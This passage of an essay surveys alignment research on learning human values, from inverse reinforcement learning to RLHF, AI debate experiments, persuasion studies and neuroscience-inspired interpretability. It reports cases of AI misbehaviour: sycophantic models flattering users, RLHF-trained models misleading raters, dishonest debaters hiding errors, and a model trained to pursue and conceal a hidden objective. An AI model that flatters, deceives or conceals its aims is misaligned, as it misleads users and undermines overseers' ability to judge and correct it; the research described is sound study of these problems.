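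Yudkowsky was describing an aim, and he did not know how to build such an AI. He wrote that doing it with ordinary programming would be "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless", because the machine would already have to be generally intelligent. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it. The entry also mentions the worry that people's values might not converge. Whether they would depends partly on how people change their minds, which psychologists can study, but Yudkowsky left the question for the AI to answer. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic, he wanted the attempt to fail visibly and safely.

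### The neuroscience of choice

*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) looked to psychology and neuroscience for evidence about human values. In one experiment it described, researchers showed men photographs of two women and asked which was more attractive. The researchers then handed each man the photograph he had chosen and asked for his reasons, but sometimes secretly swapped it for the other one. Very few men noticed the swap, and some explained that they liked the woman's smile, although the woman they had actually chosen looked solemn. If people can invent reasons for a choice they never made, an AI can't learn their values just by asking them.

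Some of the other evidence was weaker. Muehlhauser and Helm reported that moral judgements change when a room smells faintly unpleasant or when people feel clean. In 2015 the psychologists Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined many experiments on disgust and moral judgement and found a very small effect, which might be zero after accounting for unpublished results.

Muehlhauser and Helm relied most on neuroeconomics, the study of how brains make choices. Neuroscientists had found neurons in primates whose firing rates track how much value the animal expects from each available option. Muehlhauser and Helm emphasized that these signals combine the results of several processes. One process, called model-free, repeats whatever worked before, as when someone opens the cupboard where they used to keep the biscuits. Another, called model-based, considers where an action will lead, as when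 someone remembers moving the biscuits and looks in the new place. The signals also depend on a changing reference point, such as whether the person already owns the thing on offer. Muehlhauser and Helm concluded that values in the brain are "dynamic, complex, and difficult to specify", so a machine could not simply read them off as a list of goals.

Muehlhauser and Helm still hoped to find something like a list of human values. Perhaps the model-based process contained a consistent "hidden" utility function, and people's choices looked inconsistent because cruder processes often overrode it. Researchers might then measure the hidden function directly. The idea was testable, but the processes are hard to separate, and one of the brain-scanning studies they cited had found both kinds of signal mixed in the same region. Deliberate planning also isn't a reliable sign of what a person would endorse,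 since people can carefully plan revenge. Muehlhauser and Helm recognised that much of this was unsettled and asked neuroscientists, economists and philosophers to work on it.

### MIRI's idealised agents

MIRI, which Muehlhauser led at the time, went in a different direction. On 23 December 2014 it released a research agenda, with a summary in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, wanted to know how to build an agent that reliably pursues its goals, how to specify good goals, and how to make the agent accept correction when its designers have made mistakes. Four of their six research topics concerned reliability, and all four were mathematical:

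- how an agent can learn about a world that it is part of
- what makes a decision the best one available
- how to reason about logical facts without enough time to work them out
- how an agent can trust a successor more intelligent than itself

One of Soares and Fallenstein's examples shows how abstract this work was, since studying it requires no knowledge of human psychology. An agent plays the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or betray the other, against a perfect copy of itself. If the other player's choice is fixed, each player does better by betraying, so standard reasoning recommends betrayal. But a perfect copy will always make the same choice as the agent, and both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory of decisions that takes such connections into account.

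Soares and Fallenstein defended studying ideal agents by comparing the problem to chess. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a machine could in principle play perfectly, by following every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game. No computer can do that, but programmers knew from his description what their practical shortcuts were approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar foundation for intelligence, because they did not think testing alone could justify trusting a machine far more capable than its designers. In the LessWrong discussion *MIRI's technical research agenda*, one reader doubted that a useful theory of safety could come before advanced AI and thought the two would have to develop together.

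Value learning, or having an AI infer what people want from what they do or say, took up about a page and a half of the agenda. Soares and Fallenstein warned that an AI trained on examples of happy people might infer that people value human-shaped objects that look happy, and build simple animatronic figures. They wanted the AI to notice what its examples left unclear and ask. They thought it could work out which gaps mattered without "a detailed understanding of the human psyche", since people obviously care more about whether the figures are human than about whether there is a breeze. That is true of this example, but it is harder to infer what a smoker wants if they keep smoking while wanting to quit.

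### Working backwards from choices

Soares and Fallenstein called inverse reinforcement learning "a good start" on value learning. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell had introduced the method in 2000. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and looks for behaviour that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. That reward function can be more useful than a copy of the behaviour. For example, a machine that has learned that a driver wants to avoid pedestrians can apply this on a new street, where a machine that has only learned to brake where the driver braked may not know what to do.

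The algorithm needs an assumption about how people's choices relate to their preferences. Researchers usually assume that people choose better options exponentially more often. Under this assumption, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(αU), where U is the option's value to the person and α measures how consistently the person chooses well. Assuming that people always choose the best option doesn't work, because a single mistake would contradict everything the algorithm had learned.

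Suppose that coffee is worth 2 to someone and tea is worth 1. The person chooses coffee 73% of the time if α is 1 and 95% of the time if α is 3, and chooses at random if α is 0. An algorithm can reverse this calculation to infer values from choices. If α is 1 and the person chooses coffee 95% of the time, coffee must be worth about 3 units more than tea.

The formula allows for mistakes, but only random ones, which are rarer the worse they are. Kahneman and Tversky had spent decades showing that many human errors are systematic. If a smoker wants to quit but accepts a cigarette 95 times out of 100, the formula implies that the smoker strongly prefers to smoke. Another year of observations would only increase the algorithm's confidence in that conclusion.

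### The vegetarian who ate a doughnut

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman tried to fix this by giving the algorithm a better model of people. They kept the exponential rule for random slips but added false beliefs and preferences that were inconsistent over time. Noah Goodman was a cognitive scientist at Stanford, and the project had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI.

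They represented inconsistency with hyperbolic discounting, a standard model in psychology. The value of a reward *d* steps away is multiplied by 1/(1 + *kd*), where *k* measures the person's impatience. If *k* is 1 and each step is a day, the person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which feels like $55. But $110 in 31 days feels like $3.44 and $100 in 30 days like $3.23, so the person plans to wait for the $110, then takes the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives.

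In their main example, a woman called Alice sets off for a vegetarian cafe but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. To see how this can happen, suppose (with invented numbers) that the cafe is worth 10 to her and the doughnut shop 4, that *k* is 1, and that the shop is three steps away and the cafe five.

| Where Alice is | Doughnut shop | Vegetarian cafe | What she prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 ÷ 4 = 1 | 10 ÷ 6 = 1.67 | Cafe |
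| At the shop door | 4 ÷ 1 = 4 | 10 ÷ 3 = 3.33 | Doughnut shop |

Alice is "naive" because she doesn't foresee that her preference will change. Beth has the same preferences but is "sophisticated", and expects to give in if she walks past the shop. She can avoid the shop by taking a longer route of seven steps, which makes the cafe worth 10 ÷ 8, or 1.25, at the start. That is still better than the doughnut she would otherwise end up with, so she takes the longer route.

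The algorithm considers many possible people, who differ in their preferences, beliefs, impatience, foresight and tendency to make mistakes. It then calculates how likely each would be to take the observed route. In one test it was given three trips by the same person, two ending at a doughnut shop and one at the cafe by Beth's long route. A model that did not account for temptation inferred that the person preferred doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' algorithm gave a 59% chance that the person preferred the cafe, because someone who preferred doughnuts would be unlikely to go so far out of their way to reach it.

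Evans and colleagues compared the algorithm's conclusions with the judgements of ordinary people. When 120 people rated explanations for Alice's and Beth's routes, temptation and avoiding temptation got the highest ratings. When told that a noodle shop was closed, some people suggested that the walker had been heading there in the false belief that it was open. In the test with three trips, 54% of 50 people thought the person preferred the cafe. That isn't statistically different from half, but it shows that many people don't assume that others value most what they choose most often.

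This work addressed the smoker's problem directly, but only on a small map with a few restaurants. The researchers also had to know about each kind of error in advance and write it into the model. Evans and colleagues recognised that judging the algorithm against human opinion was another limit. People may be good at explaining a detour to a cafe but much worse at saying what someone wants from life.

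### Could behaviour alone reveal what people want?

Even a more powerful algorithm could not discover people's errors just by watching them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, which appeared at a leading machine learning conference in 2018. They described a person as a reward function, which contains the person's goals, and a "planner", which includes all the person's biases and turns the goals into actions, the only part an observer sees.

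A woman who wins every game of chess might be a perfect planner who wants to win, or a perfectly perverse planner who wants to lose but always chooses the worst possible move for her goals. She would make the same moves either way. The exponential rule has the same problem. If α and every value change sign, their product αU stays the same, and so does every prediction about whether the person will choose coffee or tea. Researchers normally avoid this by assuming that α is positive, meaning that people tend to choose what they want. This assumption is very reasonable, but observing the person's choices can't confirm it.

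When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that could describe it. The theory that a chess player wants to lose but picks the moves least likely to lose needs a program only slightly longer than the theory that the player wants to win and plays accordingly, because the programmer only has to reverse the goal and the planner. Some absurd explanations are among the simplest, such as the theory that everything a person does is exactly what they want to do.

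A realistic explanation would have to include a great deal of detail about people's errors, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate and why the effect seems weaker for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore expected the true explanation to be more complicated than the absurd ones, but they argued for this informally and called it a conjecture. They also showed that a wrong choice could have serious consequences, because for any policy a machine might follow, there is some possible reward function by which it would do at least half as badly as the worst possible mistake.

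People judge one another's goals and errors, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share "normative assumptions" that they did not learn from observation alone. Discovering these assumptions is a job for psychologists, and Evans and colleagues had already begun it by asking people to explain Alice's detour. But Armstrong and Mindermann cited research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. An experiment can't settle whose explanation the machine should use, so somebody would have to decide.

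*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) later examined yes-or-no decisions in which a person has to balance two kinds of mistake. Suppose a doctor treats every patient who has at least a 20% chance of a disease. That threshold implies that the doctor considers a missed case four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. Cases with an obvious diagnosis wouldn't reveal this, because every doctor would make the same decision. The paper proves that under certain conditions, uncertain cases reveal a person's exact preferences even if the person decides imperfectly. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's result because the proof limits the kinds of error a person can make.

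### Starting from what mammals want

Gopal Sarma, of Emory University's medical school, and Nick Hay, of the company Vicarious AI, suggested taking some of the starting assumptions from neuroscience. In *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016), they divided human values into those shared with other mammals, those that come from human thought, and those that come from thousands of years of culture. For the mammalian values, they used the work of neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who had identified seven emotional systems: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. These systems depend largely on evolutionarily old brain areas beneath the cortex, which Jeff Hawkins later wanted to leave out of intelligent machines.

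An AI that began with this outline might need fewer examples to learn the rest, and so make fewer harmful mistakes while learning. One of Sarma and Hay's examples was a household robot that works out that the family pet is nutritious and cooks it. A robot that already expected people to care for animals would be less likely to do that. Sarma and Hay also hoped that conflicting demands might come from compatible values. For example, if one friend wants Indian food because it is spicy and another wants Italian food because of the noodles, they might both be happy with Thai.

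The outline would help an AI guess what people feel, but not decide which feelings to serve, since rage is as much a part of mammalian emotion as care. The theory is also controversial. Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017), in *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, acknowledged that Lisa Feldman Barrett and other researchers think people largely construct emotions through social learning, and that Barrett had questioned some of the studies behind the older view.

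Many findings in psychology had recently failed to replicate, so Sarma and colleagues proposed a project to identify and repeat the studies that mattered most for understanding human values. They wanted to start with "linchpin" results, on which whole theories depend. The fate of the disgust research shows that the proposal was sensible, since engineers who build a psychological finding into an AI need to know that it is true.

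In *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018), Sarma, Safron and Hay reported that they had set up a page to collect suggestions for studies to repeat. They also proposed using simulations of worms, fruit flies and zebrafish to study safety. For example, addiction resembles an AI exploiting flaws in its reward, so researchers could compare how easily different animals become addicted and then look for changes to the simulated brain that prevent addiction. These papers seem to have had little influence at the time, although *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) later discussed the idea of mammalian values.

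### Was missing expertise the reason?

Some alignment researchers knew a good deal about the science of human values, so ignorance doesn't fully explain why the field neglected it. Muehlhauser co-wrote a survey of the neuroscience of choice two years before MIRI, which he then led, published its agenda. Bostrom and Sandberg had trained in computational neuroscience. MIRI also helped pay for Armstrong and Mindermann's work on irrationality.

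But reading a field's research doesn't replace having its experts on staff. A reader can learn that people discount the future hyperbolically, but a psychologist can also measure how much this varies between people and check whether the finding holds up. Sarma and colleagues thought that much relevant research already existed in communities that didn't know about each other. Missing expertise therefore explains the lack of experiments better than it explains the choice of mathematics.

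Yudkowsky's and Soares's training may have mattered too. Yudkowsky taught himself, Soares had been a software engineer, and people tend to choose problems they have the tools to solve. But the influence of their training is hard to separate from that of their beliefs about the problem, because people who think alignment is mathematical will hire mathematicians.

Soares and Fallenstein explained that they wanted justified confidence in machines that might be nothing like people. If the orthogonality thesis is right, knowing about human minds would help little in predicting how such a machine will behave, but a theorem about all agents would still apply to it. Yudkowsky had expressed a similar priority in 2004, when he compared arguing about an AI's values to planning the victory party before the revolution. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021), a paper from outside the field, also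 noted this preference, describing AI safety as aiming for "provably beneficial" systems.

This is probably the best explanation for MIRI's agenda, because it accounts for both the topics MIRI chose and the ones it left for later. But the evidence comes mostly from researchers' accounts of themselves, and the experiment with the swapped photographs is a reason to be cautious about such accounts. The explanation also tells us less about researchers who never expected to prove much.

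The evidence on funding is mixed. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a critical account of the field, describes AI safety researchers as sharing "overlapping funding networks", and a few funders with similar tastes could easily shape a small field. But the Future of Life Institute supported Evans and colleagues in 2015, so some money was available for cognitive science. Finding out whether funders discouraged psychologists would require examining rejected applications or asking psychologists why they never applied.

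The success of machine learning helps to explain how the research changed after 2014, though not the choices people made in 2004 or 2014. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) recounts that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the 2016 paper that Amodei co-wrote, had five topics: harmful side effects, reward hacking, supervising AI on tasks that are hard to check, safe exploration, and coping with unfamiliar situations. None of them was mainly about how people form or express values. MIRI also shifted toward machine learning. Taylor et al. (2016) set out eight research areas for advanced machine learning systems, and a talk published as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* introduced the new project.

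In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents on people's choices between pairs of short video clips. This was an early form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that human raters prefer. The mathematics usually keeps the older assumption that people choose an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so raters should prefer an answer worth one point more than another 73% of the time. The assumption worked well enough to make chatbots useful, so engineers had little immediate reason to replace it with a realistic model of human error. In 2019 Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell publicly appealed for social scientists to join the field.

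*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) is a sociological study of how the AI safety community's ideas spread through career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises the study as finding a close-knit network that has its own jargon, relies heavily on trust and reputation, and risks everyone thinking alike. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that by working outside universities, researchers avoided some of academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths. A psychologist with no connection to the forums could easily have missed the whole debate, and Sarma and Hay's paper could have gone unnoticed for the same reason.

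This is plausible, but there is less independent evidence than the number of papers suggests, because *Whose Safety?* and *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) both rely on the work of Ahmed and colleagues and on an essay by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who trace the movement's ideas to eugenics. Even if that history is accurate, it doesn't explain why MIRI chose decision theory over developmental psychology. Ahmed and colleagues explain how the ideas spread, but not why the founders chose them. Hiring records and interviews with psychologists who considered joining in the early years would be better evidence.

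## What changed when brain and behavioural scientists joined alignment research?

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist, and Amanda Askell, a philosopher, appealed for social scientists to join alignment research. Both worked at OpenAI. Like earlier writers on value learning, they assumed that nobody could write human values down as rules. They expected developers to ask people a huge number of questions instead and train an AI on the answers.

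People have biases, lack specialist knowledge and can't follow very long calculations, and their answers depend on the question's wording. If they always answered well, only the machine learning would be left to solve. An AI trained on people's answers may have no notion of truth apart from which answers people call best, so it can learn to exploit their mistakes even though nobody designed it to deceive.

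Irving and Askell thought that only experiments could show how serious this problem is, and that most AI safety researchers lacked the background to run them. In *AI safety needs social scientists*, OpenAI's announcement of the paper, they invited social scientists to apply for full-time research jobs.

### How a mild preference becomes flattery

RLHF, the method that made chatbots useful, shows how raters' psychology gets into an AI. A chatbot writes two answers to the same request, and a rater picks the one they prefer. Developers collect many of these choices and train a second network, called a reward model, to predict them by giving each answer a score. Reinforcement learning then changes the chatbot so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for straying too far from how it wrote before.

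This process can turn a small bias in the raters into a large one in the chatbot. Suppose (with invented numbers) that raters shown two equally accurate answers choose the more flattering one 60% of the time. Under the usual exponential rule, the reward model will score the flattering answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points. In the standard mathematics of RLHF, ideal training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(*r*/β), where *r* is its score and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If β is 0.1, the 0.4-point difference multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by nearly 60. A chatbot that flattered people half the time before training would do it 98% of the time afterwards.

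Sycophantic models tell people what they want to hear, and there is good evidence that people reward them for it. Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). The models endorsed what users had done about 50% more often than humans did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who got sycophantic advice about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. But they also rated the advice more highly and were more willing to use the model again. A company that trained a model on those ratings would make it more sycophantic.

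OpenAI did something like this in April 2025. An update to its GPT-4o model made ChatGPT so flattering that it praised plainly bad ideas, and the company began withdrawing the update after three days. OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the main reward that limited sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the ratings looked good, and OpenAI released it.

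Careful raters can learn to mark down flattery, but it is harder to stop them from approving wrong answers that they can't recognise as wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to check a model's answers. After the model was trained with RLHF, people mistook its wrong answers for right ones more often, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming, although the model had not become better at either task. For work that is hard to check, *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) concludes that "human approval does not indicate correctness".

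### Two machines and a judge

Irving and Askell's main example of a remedy was debate, which Irving had proposed the year before with Dario Amodei and another colleague. In a debate, two copies of an AI argue for different answers to a question, and a person reads the exchange and picks a winner. During training, each copy earns reward only by winning.

Suppose a traveller asks where to go on holiday, and one copy says Alaska and the other Bali. The first points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The traveller may have known neither fact but can still follow the argument. If both copies are good at debating, the traveller doesn't have to hear every possible argument, because the losing side would have used a better objection if it had one.

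Debate works only if lying is harder than exposing a lie. Irving and Askell suspected that the outcome depends on whether judges are above some threshold of ability, but nobody knew whether people were above it. Debaters would gain by pointing out the mistakes of good enough judges, which would improve the verdicts. If the judges were below the threshold, debaters would gain by exploiting their mistakes instead, and the verdicts might be worse than without a debate.

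AI couldn't hold a real debate in 2019, so Irving and Askell suggested that people play the machines' part. They had already built a simple version in which two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and one of them lies about it to a judge who can't see it. At the end, each player may reveal a single pixel. The honest player usually won by forcing the liar to disagree about smaller and smaller parts of the picture. But Irving and Askell didn't trust this result, because a judge could catch a human liar by asking both players to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, and a machine might lie fluently at that speed.

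They also hoped to find "superjudges", by analogy with Philip Tetlock's superforecasters. Psychologists would learn who judges debates well, whether that skill carries over from one subject to another and whether training improves it.

### Experiments with human judges

OpenAI's early studies with human debaters found ways for a dishonest debater to win. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* described the most troublesome of these, the obfuscated argument. The dishonest debater gives a long, complicated argument with a mistake hidden in it. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to find the mistake, so the judge has only a bare denial to weigh against a detailed case.

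The next experiments were discouraging too. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave people one argument for each of two answers. Their follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added counter-arguments. Judges who had only short extracts and limited time with the story were right 75% of the time, compared with 72% for those who also read the arguments.

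Later studies compared debate with "consultancy", in which one adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, where a person has to judge one capable AI without help.

| What the judges decided | Correct without help | Correct after one adviser | Correct after a debate |
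|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a story, with people as debaters (2023) | – | 74% | 84% |
| Questions about a story, with AI debaters (2024) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Claims about COVID-19, with AI debaters (2025) | 61% to 63% | 60% | 70% |
| Claims about little-known technologies, with AI debaters (2026) | 41% before debate, 51% before advice | 49% | 58% |

Debate beat a single adviser in every row, but the first two rows probably overstate how much it would help in practice. In those experiments, the debaters had read a story that the judges could not see, and software marked their quotations as genuine, so the judges had some facts they could rely on. An AI that argues about a new drug or a large computer program can't always offer evidence that is so easy to check.

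The debaters' skill also matters. Michael and colleagues recruited most of their debaters from a university debating team, and when they used GPT-4 instead, debate was no better than consultancy. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues got a better result from AI debaters by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the most persuasive. When another AI acted as the judge, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, while more persuasive single advisers led to less accurate ones. This is encouraging because it suggests that persuasive skill can help the judge when a debater faces an opponent.

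Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose COVID-19 as their topic because people already had strong opinions about it. Half of their 68 judges held mainstream views and half were sceptical. Most worryingly, only about 40% of the mainstream judges who began with the right answer kept it after an adviser argued for the wrong one. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 9% of debate sessions, compared with 23% of sessions with an adviser.

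The 2026 result is weaker than it looks. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) deliberately asked about subjects on which many people start with a false belief, such as whether supersonic airliners ever existed. The debate group's accuracy rose from 41% to 58%, only eight points above chance. Groups did better when judges voted and the votes were weighted, rising from 46% to 65%. This supports Irving and Askell's guess that teams might succeed where individuals don't.

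Other studies looked for biases that might make debate fail. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told people that an AI was right most of the time but not always, as is true for anyone supervising a good model. Seeing arguments for both answers helped people when the AI was wrong, but gave no advantage overall. In a second experiment, people searched the internet to check the AI's answers and became more confident in them, even the wrong ones.

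Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In some debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as jargon, extra length or fallacies. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average (plausible range 3 to 14). The average may be too high, because Liu and colleagues kept only the manipulated debates that had swayed at least one AI judge. The style also helped when the honest side used it, so the experiment doesn't show that liars have an advantage. But if jargon wins debates, training AIs to win them will produce jargon whether or not it helps the judge find the truth.

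### Does superhuman persuasion defeat human judges?

If style can move a verdict by several points, a very persuasive AI might move it much further. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how persuasive current models are in 18,978 conversations. The team included Christopher Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford and a research director at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body.

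The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the political topics, prepared in advance and earned more if they did well. They moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved it 4.6 points more. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate part of a £1 bonus to charity.

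The AI won mostly by saying more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did. Whether people thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

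This is a problem for any method that relies on a person's opinion after talking to one AI, including ordinary RLHF. The effect faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 over the following five to ten months, but the fading doesn't help much because raters usually judge straight away.

The results don't show that debate fails. The conversations resemble consultancy more than debate, because nobody argued the other side. The topics were political opinions with no agreed right answer, and the experiments measured how far people's views moved, not whether they moved away from the truth. Still, an AI that can make dozens of claims in a few minutes could leave its opponent too little space to answer them all. Strict word limits are a sensible response, and most of the AI debate experiments used them.

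### Circuits that make people care

Better judges would help developers reward good behaviour, but a model might still learn to care about the reward instead of people. Most people treat others decently at least some of the time when nobody is watching. Steven Byrnes, who had argued, against Jeff Hawkins, that a machine needs some source of goals, has tried to work out how the brain produces this decency.

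In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a series of posts from 2022, Byrnes divided the brain much as Hawkins did. He estimated that the part that learns during life, which includes the cortex, makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume. He called the rest (mostly the hypothalamus and brainstem) the steering subsystem, because its inborn drives and social instincts determine what the learning part is rewarded for.

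The steering circuits can't decode what the cortex has learned. A gene can't specify a reaction to "my friend lost her job", because each person learns that idea differently. Byrnes's solution begins with crude built-in detectors. For example, if the brainstem makes a baby flinch at anything small that scuttles, another circuit can learn to predict the flinch from activity in the cortex. Later, just thinking of a spider activates the prediction, and the steering circuits react.

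Byrnes thinks sympathy could develop in a similar way. The brain learns to predict its own pain, and some of the same predictions may briefly become active when a person thinks about someone else's. If the steering circuits can recognise that the thought is about another person, they can produce a different response, such as concern. He presents this as a sketch, and neuroscientists have not identified the complete circuit. The same kind of machinery would also have to produce spite, so an engineer who understood it would still have to choose which parts to copy.

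Adam Marblestone, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording had argued for a related view in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (2016). They suggested that the brain learns using different goals in different areas and at different ages, while many artificial networks learn by reducing one kind of error. For example, a baby with a simple built-in interest in things that make other things move could use it to learn what a hand looks like. If they are right, much of what makes people human may lie in these goals, and scientists could try to discover them.

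Marblestone wrote *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, the 2024 roadmap, with 14 others, including Anthony Zador, who five years earlier had written with Yann LeCun that fears of machines seeking power were misplaced. The roadmap compares eight ways in which neuroscience might help, including inferring the brain's reward signals, training AI on recordings of brain activity and using neuroscience methods to examine AI. It proposes copying particular human abilities, such as cooperation and reliable perception, but not human behaviour as a whole, which includes prejudice and aggression.

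The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, an essay by one of the roadmap's authors, illustrates the problem of reliable perception with an image classifier. The classifier correctly identified the author's dog as a chihuahua, but confidently called it a microwave after the image was altered with noise too slight for a person to notice. Larger models and more data have not removed this weakness, and brains seem much less prone to it.

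### Lesions, recordings and a Donkey Kong transistor

Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network computes its outputs, already borrows heavily from neuroscience. Researchers record which artificial neurons respond to which inputs, much as physiologists record from an animal's visual cortex. They also switch off parts of the network to see what it can no longer do, which resembles studying a brain injury, or increase a part's activity, which resembles stimulating the brain electrically.

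Some of the mathematics also came from neuroscience. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field explained the responses of cells in the visual cortex by assuming that the brain represents each image with a few active elements from a large set. Anthropic later used a similar idea to separate the mixed activity inside Claude into "features" that people can often interpret. When its researchers strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in 2024, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

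These methods can also produce convincing nonsense. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied them to a chip from the 1970s that engineers understand completely. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors while it ran three video games, and then removed the transistors one at a time. Just under half of the removals made no difference, and just under half stopped every game. Some stopped only one game, because the missing transistor did a simple job, such as adding numbers, that happened to matter for that game. A careless researcher might have concluded that the transistor was specifically for playing Donkey Kong.

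Recordings were also misleading. Some transistors' activity tracked the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, which wrongly suggested that their function was to represent brightness. None of the standard methods revealed how the chip was organised.

Jonas and Kording's main recommendation was to test methods on systems where somebody already knows the answer, and researchers can do this with AI. Interpretability researchers often reply instead that they have a great advantage over neuroscientists, because they can record every artificial neuron and repeat any experiment exactly. This reply is weaker, because Jonas and Kording had the same advantage and it wasn't enough.

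In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people could discover a model's hidden objective. They trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models liked, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, and to conceal this. Four teams who hadn't been told the objective then tried to discover what was wrong with the model. The three teams that could examine its internals and training data succeeded, and the team that could only talk to it failed. This is good evidence that such access helps, but the successful teams got some of their clues from the training data, so the result doesn't show how much the neuroscience-like methods contributed.

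In 2018, a DeepMind team that included the neuroscientist Matthew Botvinick reported what happened when they deleted individual neurons from image-recognition networks. Neurons with an obvious meaning, such as those that responded mainly to cats, were no more important than neurons whose responses no one could interpret. Researchers who study only the parts they can interpret may therefore miss most of what a network does.

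### Too slow, too risky or too different?

Powerful AI may arrive before neuroscientists can explain human kindness. Even The Transmitter's essay, which argues for the research, says scientists poorly understand many of the abilities that matter most for safety. Byrnes could reply that researchers need to understand only the steering circuits, which are a small part of the brain. That is a smaller task, but the hypothalamus lies deep in the brain, where recording from living people is difficult, and animal studies can show only some of what matters in human social life. Experiments with human judges have been much quicker because they need little more than volunteers and a chatbot.

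Another objection is that research meant for safety might speed up AI. Bostrom had the same worry about brain emulation. The roadmap favours projects that improve safety without making AI much more capable. Byrnes argues that scientists should work out the steering circuits before anyone fully understands how the cortex learns, because knowledge of the steering circuits mostly concerns motives, while knowledge of how the cortex learns would help people build powerful machines. The distinction is useful but imperfect, since a good set of built-in rewards could also help an AI learn faster.

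The most serious doubt is whether findings about brains apply to language models at all. A language model has no hypothalamus and learns from text, and its training rewards are nothing like hunger or a parent's smile. Byrnes accepts much of this. He expects the most dangerous AI to learn more as a brain does, so he is preparing for machines that don't exist yet. If systems descended from today's language models become that dangerous first, his work will be much less useful. The objection applies less to interpretability, because it borrows experimental methods and researchers can check whether each one works on a network.

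Research on human judges avoids the problem entirely, since the brains in question belong to the raters.

### What the laboratories use

By late 2026, research on raters had affected AI laboratories' practices more than research on the brain had. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI added sycophancy to its pre-release checks. It also used an automated sycophancy score in training GPT-5, released in August 2025. GPT-4o scored 0.145 on that measure and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052 (lower is better).

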